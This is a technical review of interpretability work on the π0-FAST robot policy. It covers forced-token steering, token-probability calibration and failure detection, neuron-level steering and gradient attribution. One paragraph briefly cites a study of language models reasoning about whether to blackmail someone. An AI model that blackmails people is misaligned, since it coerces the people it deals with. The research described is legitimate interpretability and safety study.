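In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) forced a few tokens of their own into the output of a trained π0-FAST policy while it controlled a real arm. They let the policy generate the rest of the chunk and recorded which object the robot picked up. When they forced the first two tokens, the robot always picked up the object they intended. This is the most direct causal evidence available on what FAST tokens do, but it is weaker support for their broader claim that early tokens carry the overall meaning of a motion and later ones only refine it.

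### From a key press to a forced token

Chan and Kao call their method Token Steering and designed it so that people, including those with limited movement, could correct a robot without taking over from it. The user presses a key for left, right, forward, back, up or down. Software multiplies that direction by a chosen speed, which gives a velocity for the hand, and converts it into joint velocities:

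joint velocities = J(q)⁺ × hand velocity

Here q is the current joint positions, J(q) is the matrix that relates joint speeds to hand speeds, and ⁺ marks its pseudoinverse, which gives joint speeds that produce the desired hand velocity. The software extends the result to a full chunk and encodes it with FAST to produce a string of steering tokens.

Only some of those tokens go into the policy's output. The start index b, counted from 0, is the first position to be replaced, and the window size w is the number of tokens replaced. With b = 0 and w = 2, the first two steering tokens replace the policy's own first two. The policy then generates the remaining tokens as if it had generated those two itself.

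The robot was a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper, one camera behind it and one on its wrist. It ran the π0-FAST model trained on DROID, without further training. Each chunk had 10 steps and 8 action dimensions (seven joints and the gripper), so the decoder needed 80 integers. The policy's strings were 8 to 36 tokens long, including two end tokens. The end tokens are probably the vertical bar and the end-of-sequence token that *tokenizer.py* puts after the actions, which would leave 6 to 34 tokens for the motion.

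### Two tokens are enough to choose a block

In the first test, a bowl stood under the gripper with four colored blocks around it, to the left, right, front and back. The instruction was "pick up the block and place it in the bowl", so any block would do. Chan and Kao steered towards one of the four for one second, at a hand speed of 1 m/s, and varied the number of forced tokens:

| Forced tokens, from the start of the string | Robot chose the intended block | Mean path efficiency |
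|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.724 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.663 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.602 |
| 6 | 94% | 0.564 |

If steering had no effect and each block was the target equally often, the robot would choose the intended block 25% of the time, even if the policy picked one block more often than the others. Chan and Kao don't give the number of trials, but all four rates would fit 16 trials per window, with 6, 16, 16 and 15 successes. In that case, six or more successes would happen by chance about one time in five, so the 38% is no evidence that one token steers the arm. The probability of getting 16 out of 16 by chance would be about one in four billion.

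Path efficiency is the straight-line distance to the block divided by the distance the hand actually traveled. An efficiency of 0.663 means a path about 51% longer than the straight line, and 0.564 means one about 77% longer. Chan and Kao often saw the arm overshoot the block with larger windows. They averaged efficiency over successful trials only, so the figure for one token may largely describe trials in which the policy was already heading for that block. The decline from two tokens to six is a fairer comparison, because nearly all of those trials succeeded.

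Two tokens may have such a large effect because the first eight slots hold the average commands of the seven joints and the gripper. The other waves sum to zero over a fully executed chunk, so once a forced token has set a joint's average velocity, the policy's later tokens can't change how far that joint turns.

If a forced token sets the base joint's mean integer to 16, the joint's mean normalized velocity is about 0.5. The policy can still add 10 units of the slowest wave, so that the joint starts at 0.95 and slows to 0.06, but the joint turns exactly as far as it would at a constant 0.5. Each additional forced token can stop the policy from controlling how far another joint turns, which would explain the overshooting.

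On a Franka arm, the first joint turns the whole arm around its base, while the shoulder and elbow do most of the reaching forward and back. If the first token holds only the base joint's mean, forcing that token alone should help with the left and right blocks and do little for the other two. Splitting the 38% from the single-token trials by direction would test this.

### Where in the string the forced tokens go

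Chan and Kao then kept the window at two tokens and moved its start index from 0 to 3. According to their project page, the robot chose the intended block in 100% of trials at index 0, and the rate fell to 12% as the window moved later. The robot still picked up blocks and put them in the bowl, but the key press no longer determined which block it chose.

They conclude that the first tokens, which encode slow waves, set the "global motion semantics", and that later tokens encode progressively finer local details. The result does show that forcing two tokens at the start steers this robot far better than forcing two tokens a little later. But the 12% is weak evidence of steering in the wrong direction, because it would fit 2 successes in 16 trials, and luck alone would give two or fewer about one time in five.

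Frequency is a doubtful explanation for the drop, because the steering tokens may have contained no fast waves. Chan and Kao state only that the software "padded" the joint velocity to the length of the chunk. They also describe a one-second velocity, so the software most likely repeated the same velocity at all ten steps. A constant command has only a mean, so the steering chunk would consist of eight integers that can differ from zero, followed by 72 zeros.

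What each pair of forced tokens contained would depend on how many integers a token covers. Two simple cases show the range:

| Start index | One integer per token | Two integers per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Means of joints 1 and 2 | Means of joints 1 to 4 |
| 1 | Means of joints 2 and 3 | Means of joints 3 to 6 |
| 2 | Means of joints 3 and 4 | Means of joints 5 to 7 and the gripper |
| 3 | Means of joints 4 and 5 | Means of joint 7 and the gripper, then zeros |

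With one integer per token, even the last window holds only mean terms, which have the lowest frequency. The test would then compare joints instead of frequencies, and it would be no surprise that the base and shoulder steer the hand better than the elbow and forearm. With two integers per token, the last window sets the final wrist joint and the gripper and includes the first zeros. Longer tokens would reach the zeros sooner.

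Those zeros can't encode a direction, because they are the same for left, right, forward and back. A smooth motion already has zeros in many of the same slots, so forcing them there changes almost nothing, and the robot should still finish its task.

The software might instead have padded with zeros, so that the joints moved at the first step and stopped for the other nine. A command of 1 at the first step alone produces nonzero integers for all ten waves, so the later steering tokens would also carry a direction, making the test fairer. But the integer for the mean would be only 3, compared with 32 for a constant command of 1. Such a small average command fits poorly with the 100% success from two forced tokens. Publishing the 80 integers of one steering chunk would show which padding the software used.

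### Tokens that land in other slots or come too late

Even if the later steering tokens did carry a direction, they might have applied it to the wrong joint. The forced tokens are certain to fill their intended slots only at start index 0. At later start indices, the policy generates the first tokens itself, and these can cover more or fewer integers than the steering tokens at the same positions.

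Suppose the steering string begins with the single-integer tokens 12, −3, 0 and 8, for the first four joints, and the start index is 2. If the policy's own first two tokens cover three integers instead of two, the forced 0 and 8 go to the fourth and fifth joints. The 8, which should have moved the elbow, rotates the forearm instead. The fall in steering success would then come from a mismatch between the policy's own tokens and the steering string, regardless of the tokens' frequencies.

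A mismatch can also make decoding fail, and the resulting chunk of zeros doesn't always keep the robot still. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026), an audit of a robot safety leaderboard, describes a version of π0-FAST in which the zeros became a fixed drifting motion. That policy failed in all 2,800 test episodes. It had been trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters. A fully trained version ran normally in the same software, so the fault lay in the LoRA version's released weights or configuration.

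In a steering experiment, a leftward drift caused by a decoding failure would look like a response to the left key. Chan and Kao's robot completed its task too reliably for this to have happened often, but anyone who repeats the experiment should count decoding failures.

Early tokens may also have more influence because they come first. At start index 3, the policy has already written three tokens, and if each covers at least one integer, they have set the average velocities of at least three joints. If those joints are moving the hand to the right, two more tokens may be unable to bring it back. The policy also conditions everything that follows on its own first tokens. Coming first would give early tokens some extra influence in any autoregressive policy, including one that wrote binned commands, so their greater influence isn't by itself evidence that they encode slow waves.

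### A total effect over many chunks

Chan and Kao measured a total effect, in the sense used for the knocked-over cup. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) credits the computer scientist Judea Pearl with formalizing the general distinction, in which a direct effect can be measured by holding intermediate variables fixed. For one FAST chunk, the intermediate variables are the later tokens. For a whole episode, they also include every later image and chunk.

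Several steps separate the forced tokens from the choice of a block. The forced tokens change the chunk, partly through the tokens that the policy adds. The arm then moves, the cameras show the hand in a new place, and the policy generates a new chunk from those images. At DROID's usual 15 commands per second, a ten-step chunk lasts two-thirds of a second, so one second of steering covers about two chunks. The policy generated the chunks for the rest of the episode without forced tokens.

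The robot could therefore choose the left block only because the first second had brought its hand close to it. "Pick up the block" doesn't specify which block, and the nearest one is an obvious choice. The forced tokens would then have meant only "move left for a moment", and the policy would have chosen the block based on the images.

Chan and Kao's entropy test is their only measurement of what happens inside the chunk. They wanted to know whether unfamiliar tokens would make the policy produce the same continuation everywhere. They scattered blocks in 20 arrangements and steered in four directions in each, forcing two tokens every time, for a total of 80 trials. Then they computed the entropy of the policy's probabilities for each later token. Entropy was fairly low for the third token, rose sharply for the fourth, and fell again late in the string. The policy did not produce the same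 continuation everywhere.

This is evidence that the policy still responds to the scene after steering. It is weaker evidence that the resulting motions vary, because the same integers can be written as many different token strings. The low entropy of the third token also has several possible causes. Joints often move together, so the velocities of the first two joints may make the third's easy to predict, or the way the encoder groups integers into tokens may leave few tokens that can follow the forced ones.

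In another test, Chan and Kao placed a blue cube, a green cube and two longer blocks, one blue and one green, around the bowl and named one of them in each instruction. Without steering, the policy chose the wrong object every time for "green cube" and for "blue rectangular block". When they forced two tokens to encode motion towards the correct object at 0.5 m/s, success on both instructions rose to 100%, even though steering tokens made up less than a quarter of all tokens in the episode.

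The forced tokens encoded a velocity, and a person who knew where the green cube was had chosen its direction. The tokens did not mean "green cube", since the same two tokens would lead the hand to a different object if the blocks were moved. The policy may have grasped the cube because it was within reach, without understanding the instruction any better than before.

The results of the user study depend even more on human input. Seven users, who had up to three practice trials per task, steered the robot with short bursts of key presses, each of which forced four tokens at 0.5 m/s. In one task, the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. Success rose from 10.0% without steering to 72.5% with it, and the median time for successful trials fell from 74 to 42 seconds.

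In the other task, the robot had to swap two sponges among three plates. Each of the three moves counted for a third of the score, and steering raised the score from 16.7% to 93.8%. Without steering, the robot never completed a swap. π0-FAST has no memory of earlier images, so the users kept track of where each sponge started.

These are large gains for a method that needs no training, and they make a good case for using Token Steering to help a robot. But they reveal little about what a token means, because a user who saw the arm miss could press another key, and five rough instructions could score the same as one precise one.

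Chan and Kao also observed that the robot closed the drawer gently, which they credit to the tokens the policy generated after the forced ones. They expect that a controller using only the key presses would have slammed it. That may be right, but the policy can't reduce a joint's average velocity once a forced token has set it. The gentleness must have come from the timing within the chunk, from the other joints, or from the chunks between key presses.

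### Controls that would separate the explanations

The researchers could answer some of these questions without new robot trials. If they saved the images and token strings, they could expand every forced token into its integers and list the slots those integers filled. This would show how many of the "high-frequency" tokens contained anything other than means and zeros, and how many landed on the wrong joint.

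With the saved images, they could also run the policy without steering, replace one token in its string with another that stands for the same number of integers, and compute the direct and total effects on that chunk. Because decoding is linear, the difference between these effects is exactly the policy's contribution.

For example, replacing a base-joint mean of −6 with 16 raises all ten normalized commands by 0.70 if everything else stays fixed. If the regenerated chunk shows this same shift in the base joint but also bends the elbow further, the extra bend is the policy's response to the forced token. If nothing else changes, the policy did not respond to the token, and the change in motion came only from decoding it.

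The most informative control on the robot would change the decoded velocities instead of the tokens. The software would decode the policy's unsteered chunk, then set the same joints' average velocities to the values the forced tokens would have given them. If the robot picked the intended block as often as with forced tokens, the steering would have worked by moving the hand and changing the images. If forced tokens worked clearly better, the policy must also have adapted the rest of the chunk to them.

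A fair test of position has to match the slots. An experimenter could choose an action dimension and a wave, change that integer in the policy's own list, and re-encode the list, instead of forcing the fourth and fifth tokens. Forcing the new string up to and including that slot puts the integer in the right place. Re-encoding also avoids unusual token boundaries, which the *TOAST* experiments found to be improbable for a policy trained on only one way of splitting the list into tokens. The change should also be the same size for every wave.

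The steering motion also needs substantial nonzero coefficients besides the mean. The earlier example of a gripper that closes halfway through a ten-step chunk would work, because its mean is zero and its five nonzero integers would fall in slots 15, 31, 47, 63 and 79. Reversing all five signs makes the gripper open at the same moment. The two chunks have identical first tokens if these cover only the means, yet one grasps a sponge and the other drops it. If forcing the later tokens switched the robot between grasping and dropping, those tokens would be more than local refinements for the gripper, even if they were only that for the arm.

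Liu and colleagues tested coarse and fine tokens more directly with their own tokenizer, OAT, which can decode the beginning of a string without the rest. A real robot placed a ball in a cup in 7 of 20 trials when the decoder used only the first of eight tokens, 11 with two, 13 with four, and 16 with all eight. With fewer than four tokens, the hand often came close without getting the ball fully into the cup, as one would expect if later tokens add precision. FAST can't decode an incomplete list, but a researcher could set all the integers after a chosen slot to zero and run the robot on the result.

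Testing whether a token steers the arm because it comes early or because it encodes a slow wave requires a policy that writes its tokens in a different order. *TOAST* trained policies that write all the waves of one action dimension before moving on to the next, so the base joint's fastest wave comes before the shoulder's mean. Chan and Kao's result would be better explained by frequency if forcing the shoulder's mean still steered the arm from its later position, and by early position if forcing the base joint's fast waves steered it better.

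The policy may also respond differently to a forced token than to the tokens it normally produces if the forced token was unusual in training. For example, to move the hand sideways at 1 m/s from half a meter away, the base joint alone would have to turn at 2 radians per second. If the joint's recorded velocities mostly lay between −0.6 and 0.6, the mean integer would be 105, which would have appeared rarely or never in training.

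Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with the same problem in language models. In *Thought Branches*, they inserted sentences into the written reasoning of models that were deciding whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. For a robot, the equivalent would be to sample many pairs of first tokens from the policy, keep those that take the hand left, and force the policy to use one of them.

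Chan and Kao's artificial tokens had large effects, so the greater concern is that they exaggerate a token's influence rather than hide it. Sampling can also produce strings that won't decode. In the FAST policy that *ReAT* checked, 263 of 300 randomly sampled strings were invalid, slightly more than with greedy decoding. Discarding invalid strings could leave an unrepresentative set of motions, so the experimenter would have to report how many were discarded for each direction.

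Macar and colleagues also counted how often they had to remove an idea before the model stopped bringing it back. A robot can similarly undo the effect of a forced token by turning back towards its original block in the next chunk. An experimenter could steer for one chunk, then two, then three, and record when the arm stops turning back. If one chunk is enough only when it brings the hand closer to the new block than to the old one, the hand's distance from each block explains the choice better than anything in the token.

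## Token probabilities and weights inside pi0-FAST

Chan and Kao chose the tokens they forced, so their experiments can't explain why π0-FAST outputs a particular token when nobody interferes. To explain that, a researcher has to look at the probabilities the network gives to its vocabulary entries, or at the weights that produce those probabilities. Both are easy to extract from a released model, but they are hard to interpret because a FAST vocabulary entry doesn't specify a movement by itself.

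### What a saliency map for one token computes

A saliency map marks the parts of an input to which an output is most sensitive. For token number i, the output is usually the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to that token, and the map is its gradient:

S = ∇ₓ log p(Tᵢ | x, T₁, …, Tᵢ₋₁)

Here x stands for the image's pixels or the vectors that represent the instruction's words. If the gradient is large at a pixel, changing that pixel slightly would noticeably raise or lower the token's log-probability.

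The formula holds the earlier tokens fixed, so the map omits any influence that passed through them. A cup, like the four points in the spline experiment, may barely show up in a late token's map even though its position determined the first token.

The map also depends on the alternatives. The network gives every vocabulary entry v a score z_v and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the chosen entry k, the gradient works out as

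∇ log p_k = Σ_v p_v (∇z_k − ∇z_v)

so each alternative counts in proportion to its probability. With binning, the alternatives are other values for the same joint at the same moment. With FAST, some of them may be other ways of cutting the same integers into tokens. If the main rival of (0,0,0) is (0,0) with another 0 to follow, the map highlights whatever in the image tips the balance between two ways of writing one motion.

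If the map for the third token highlights the cup, the cup's pixels affect the choice among vocabulary entries at that point in the string. An engineer can't conclude from the map that the cup made the arm turn left.

### How merging distorts confidence

Merging causes a similar problem for anyone who reads a token's probability as the policy's confidence in a movement. Suppose the policy is about to write the first token of a chunk and considers four entries:

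| Next token | Probability | First coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| (8,0) | 0.40 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 8 |
| (7,0) | 0.20 | 7 |
| (8,1) | 0.15 | 8 |

The policy is more certain about the first coefficient than about the whole token. The top token has a probability of only 40%, but three of the four entries begin with 8, and their probabilities add up to 80%. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is −Σ p log₂ p. It is 1.90 bits over the tokens and 0.72 bits over the first coefficient.

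Some of the 1.18-bit gap is information about the second coefficient, and how much depends on which integer the policy would write after a lone 8. If it would always write 2, the four entries stand for four different pairs of coefficients, and the whole gap is uncertainty about the second one. If it would always write 0, the pair 8 and 0 has a total probability of 65%, and only 0.56 bits of the gap concern the second coefficient. The other 0.62 bits concern where the token ends, though even this can carry information about later integers. For example, the toy encoder from earlier writes 8, 0, 0 as a lone 8 followed by (0,0), because it learned to merge the zeros first.

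Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with the same integer partly solves this problem. The calculation uses the vocabulary file and the probabilities the policy has already computed. If every token stands for whole integers, the sum is the policy's exact probability for the next coefficient, given the tokens it has written so far. A saliency map can use the logarithm of this sum instead of a single token's log-probability, so that the map no longer reflects how the policy divides probability between the tokens (8,0) and 8.

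The sum covers only the first coefficient. For the second, the researcher would have to run the policy one step further after the lone 8, and for the fortieth, they would have to add up far too many possible strings. Sampling complete strings and counting how often each integer appears in that slot is more practical, provided most samples decode.

Entropy also ignores how far apart the integers are. In a ten-step chunk, changing the mean integer from 8 to 7 shifts a joint's average command by 0.032 normalized units, so splitting the probability between them leaves little uncertainty about the movement. A policy that gives 90% to 8 and 10% to −8 has a lower entropy, 0.47 bits, but puts a tenth of its probability on turning the joint the other way. The standard deviation of the integer is 4.8 here, compared with 0.4 for the split between 8 and 7.

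### Predicting failure from token scores

Most researchers who use these probabilities want to know whether the robot is about to fail. Their scores were defined for policies with simpler tokens. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), for example, defines its token-based scores for a policy that outputs one token per degree of freedom.

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the selected tokens and checked whether the average matched the robot's success rate. For two models with a separate token or set of tokens for each action dimension, they also checked each dimension separately. The calibration error differed between dimensions by up to a factor of two, and correcting each one separately reduced the overall error by almost 20% in some cases. They couldn't analyze dimensions separately for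 the model NORA, because its tokenizer, like FAST, mixes them all. NORA's calibration error also followed its success rate less closely, and they suggest that compressed action tokens may be one reason.

A more basic problem is that a policy can assign high confidence to its next movement even after the task has become impossible. For example, a robot that has knocked a cup over may still reach with high confidence for the place where the cup used to be. Zollo and Zemel found that confidence separated successful from failed attempts best around the middle of a task and worse near the end.

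*SAFE* (2025) tested token scores on π0-FAST. The policy attempted ten long simulated tasks from LIBERO and succeeded 60.2% of the time. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well each score separated failures from successes. This is the chance, in percent, that a random failed attempt gets a higher failure score than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50. They held out three "unseen" tasks from the training of the detectors that needed it, and repeated the test with three different splits.

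| Failure score | OpenVLA, seen / unseen tasks | π0-FAST, seen / unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable token | 50.3 / 53.8 | 61.3 / 69.4 |
| Average log-probability | 44.1 / 51.6 | 52.5 / 58.0 |
| Highest entropy | 52.9 / 53.1 | 46.7 / 63.0 |
| Average entropy | 45.3 / 50.0 | 50.9 / 58.6 |
| Spread of ten sampled motions | 62.8 / 65.4 | 77.0 / 74.5 |
| Trained detector (LSTM) | 70.2 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 84.5 |

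Token scores do poorly on π0-FAST, but merging can't be the main reason, because they do even worse on OpenVLA, which gives each action dimension its own token. The results also vary a lot with the tasks chosen. The highest-entropy score is slightly worse than guessing at separating failures from successes on one set of tasks, but reaches 63.0 on the other.

The fifth row is more encouraging for measuring uncertainty in FAST. The researchers sampled ten action chunks, decoded them and measured how much the commands differed. Two token strings that split the same integers differently decode to the same commands, so they add nothing to this spread. The spread separated failures from successes better than any of the token scores, but generating ten samples took π0-FAST 2.21 times as long as generating one.

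The trained detector uses the activations in the network's last layer, before they become token scores. It had the advantage of learning from attempts labeled as successes or failures. The failures may also have been easy to detect, since π0-FAST typically failed in this simulation by moving the arm into strange positions outside the camera's view. On a real arm, with a more varied set of 13 tasks, no method scored above 64 on unseen tasks.

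Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, made much better use of the token scores by keeping them in order. They trained π0-FAST on a toy kitchen and labeled each chunk by whether the robot needed help. For each token in a chunk, they recorded the entropy, negative log-probability and two other measures of uncertainty. A small transformer then predicted the chunk's label from the whole sequence of scores.

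On 160 attempts at familiar tasks, this classifier was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a threshold on entropy. The threshold flagged slightly more of the chunks where the robot needed help (82% against 78%), but only 32% of its flags were correct, compared with 80% of the classifier's. In a separate analysis of timing, the classifier flagged 47% of the chunks in failed attempts and 5% of those in successful ones.

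Karli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in these policies is "inherently temporal". Within a chunk, though, FAST tokens run from slow waves to fast ones, so the classifier's input was ordered by frequency, not time. The classifier may have learned that uncertainty about the average commands matters more than uncertainty about the fast waves or about where a run of zeros ends. It could also have used the number of tokens, which tends to be small when the robot barely moves. Training the classifier on the length alone, or on the same scores in shuffled order, would show how much length and order each contribute.

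The token-based scores don't apply to policies that act by flow matching, because these policies have no comparable token probabilities. *VLAConf* (2026) gives this as its reason for estimating confidence from such a policy's internal activations.

### Scoring whole motions with FAST tokens

A flow-matching policy can still use token probabilities if it learns to predict tokens on the side. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing*, trained the vision-language model to predict FAST tokens while an action expert learned to produce the commands. Their method, TokenPB, has the expert propose 16 motions, encodes each one as tokens, and asks how probable the vision-language model finds each string:

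score = (1/L) Σ log p(cₗ | o, c₁, …, cₗ₋₁)

where c₁ to c_L are the string's tokens and o is the observation. The robot executes the motion with the highest score.

With Qwen2.5-VL as the vision-language model, success on LIBERO rose from 93.9% for a single proposal to 96.8%. Across three models on a real robot, the average gain was 17.1 points. Picking one of the 16 proposals at random did not improve success in simulation, so the token probabilities must contain useful information about whole motions.

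The choice of tokens made a large difference. In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues write each FAST token's number in ordinary digits, so that token 271 becomes 2, 7, 1, instead of using FAST's own vocabulary entries. They call this Textual FAST. The vision-language model had already learned digits in its earlier training. The 16-proposal method reached 96.8% with Textual FAST and 94.4% with plain FAST. The plain FAST result is half a point above the single-proposal baseline, less than the gap between the paper's two figures for that baseline (93.9% in one table and 93.2% in another).

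Textual FAST is even harder to interpret digit by digit. The probability that the first digit is 2 combines the probabilities of tokens 2, 20 to 29, 200 to 299 and so on, which have nothing physical in common. A saliency map for that digit would only show which inputs led the model to favor token numbers starting with 2.

Averaging over tokens can also give a less probable string a higher score. For example, a string of four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of 6.3%. Adding four tokens at 0.9 each lowers the total to 4.1% but raises the average score. Slight jitter splits runs of zeros and makes a FAST string longer, so the method could favor a jittery motion if the extra tokens were easy to predict.

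That doesn't seem to happen with strong jitter. The team added noise to 15 of the 16 proposals in one test, and the method picked the clean one almost every time at a noise level of 10%. This is fairly easy for FAST, since noise fills the fast waves with integers that rarely occur in demonstrations. The real-robot gains are better evidence because the method had to choose among motions that all came from the same expert.

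### Reading the weights

Probabilities show what the network favors at one moment. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for the parts that push it towards particular entries. They studied the feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the input separately. A block's output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

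Each neuron i has a fixed vector wᵢ, called a value vector, and fᵢ(x) is how active the neuron is for input x. To label a value vector, the researchers multiplied it by the output vector of every vocabulary entry, as the network does with its final activations, and listed the entries with the highest scores. One vector in layer 15 gives high scores to "strong", "tough" and "toughness", and another in layer 18 gives high scores to given names.

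Researchers drew ten value vectors at random from each layer and counted a vector as interpretable if at least four of its top 30 tokens shared a pattern. The proportion of interpretable vectors was about the same before and after the model was trained to control robots, even though the trained policy outputs only action tokens. After this training, action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top 100 tokens in every layer and were most common in the last.

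Häon and colleagues take this to mean that the model refines its actions from the earliest layers on, with no sharp switch from understanding the task to controlling the arm. The evidence for the early layers is indirect. Later layers transform what an early layer writes, so an early vector that points towards an action token may not raise that token's probability. The weights also don't show how often a neuron is active.

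The team then compared the general π0-FAST model with the version trained further on DROID. The entries whose frequency in the top-100 lists changed most were nearly all action tokens. Some became much more common and others rarer, presumably because recordings of one type of arm use some tokens constantly and others hardly at all. Common words from the DROID instructions appeared about 1.2 times as often as before.

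These lists don't map neurons to movements. The paper lists action tokens only by number. One vector in the first layer, for instance, favors tokens 701, 689, 706 and 695. A token's number doesn't identify a joint or a frequency, because the same token sets different coefficients depending on the slot where it starts. Looking up the integers behind token 701 would give the coefficients' values, but not which joints or frequencies they belong to.

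The neuron's activity, fᵢ(x), might indicate where the tokens it favors start, because it changes from one position in the string to the next while the value vector stays fixed. If a neuron were active only while the policy wrote the first token, the tokens it favors would always start at slot 0, and one could tell which joints they move. To find such a neuron, one would have to record its activity and the starting slot of each token over many chunks.

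### Steering with words

For their robot experiments, Häon and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing neurons according to English words such as "slow", whose meaning doesn't depend on where the next action token falls in the sequence. They judged the effect by the decoded motion.

The researchers trained π0-FAST on two tasks with a UR5 arm. The first had 75 demonstrations of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height. The second had 120 demonstrations of the arm carrying a toy seal to a plate at one of three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. To steer the arm lower, the researchers picked six value vectors whose top entries most often included "low". They did the same with "high" to steer it higher, "slow" or "safe" to slow it down, and "fast" or "risk" to speed it up. While the policy ran, they held the activity of the six corresponding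 neurons at 10.

They compared this with three baselines: no intervention, six randomly chosen vectors, and the words themselves added to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket". Each condition had ten runs:

| Condition | Penguin: maximum height | Seal: predicted speed |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" or "slow" vectors | Lowest of all conditions | Slowest of all conditions |
| "High" or "fast" vectors | Close to no intervention | Close to no intervention |
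| Random vectors | Close to no intervention | Close to no intervention |
| Words added to the instruction | Weaker effect than the vectors | Weaker effect than the vectors |

Steering therefore worked in only one direction on each task. The researchers suggest that the policy's normal motion may already count as high and fast. That is plausible but would need checking, because the demonstrations also included medium and low or slow versions. The labels are also not very clean, because two of the six "low" vectors also have "high" among their top entries.

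At every step of the speed test, the team computed what the policy would do under each condition from the same images, but the robot executed only the motion computed without intervention. Differences between the conditions therefore can't come from the arm having moved somewhere else and seen a different scene, as they can in Chan and Kao's experiments with forced tokens.

However, a decoding failure could look like slowness. This policy commands joint positions, and if a string doesn't decode, the official decoder returns the same position for every step of the chunk, so the predicted hand would hardly move. The random vectors make a general disturbance a less likely explanation, but one of the "slow" vectors also favors several action tokens, so it could affect the strings in ways that a random vector doesn't. Häon and colleagues don't report how many strings failed to decode.

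Even if every string decoded, the experiment links a group of neurons only to the speed of a whole motion. The researchers held the neurons at 10 throughout the string, so the slower motion could come from smaller coefficients in the first token, changes in many later tokens, or both.

### When gradients give the wrong answer

To find which part of the network led to a particular token, a researcher would normally use activation patching. She runs the policy on a normal input and on a corrupted one, such as an instruction with "left" changed to "right". She then repeats the corrupted run with one internal activation a replaced by its value from the normal run, and measures the change in some output M:

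effect = M(a ← a_normal) − M(a_corrupted)

Each activation needs its own run, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

effect ≈ (a_normal − a_corrupted) · ∇M

This assumes the network responds linearly between the two inputs. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested that assumption on two policies, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5. They took 10,000 time steps from LIBERO demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways, from swapping in synonyms to deleting the text. For some layers, they then compared the estimates with the actual effects of patching.

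In GR00T N1.7, the gradient estimate and the real effect agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For several of π0.5's layers, reversing directions in the instruction had a strongly negative effect, but the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, so a researcher who relied on the gradient would have dismissed layers that mattered.

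These numbers don't carry over to π0-FAST, because π0.5 acts here through a continuous flow-matching expert, and Wulff and Cangelosi measured the error in its predicted motion, without any action tokens. The continuous output can't fully explain the failure, since GR00T N1.7 also uses flow matching. The results still show that a gradient method can work well in one robot policy and fail in another, so it needs checking in each, including π0-FAST.

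A saliency map based on the gradient of a token's probability can miss an important part of the image, because the gradient is tiny when the probability is close to its maximum. Suppose π0-FAST is choosing between two tokens, and the first scores 7 higher, which gives it a probability of 99.9%. Removing the cup from the image would lower that lead by 10. An estimate based on the gradient puts the new probability at about 99.0%, but it would actually be 4.7%. The map could therefore leave the cup dark even though removing it would make the other token more likely.

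No known study traces a single FAST token through the network to a robot's decision. The methods exist, and π0-FAST's weights are public. A first attempt could use the first token of a chunk, because that token's starting slot is certain. A researcher would edit the cup out of the image, patch activations from the original run into the edited run one at a time, and measure the summed probability of all tokens that begin with the original integer. She would then decode the completed strings to see whether the parts of the network that restore the integer also restore the movement.
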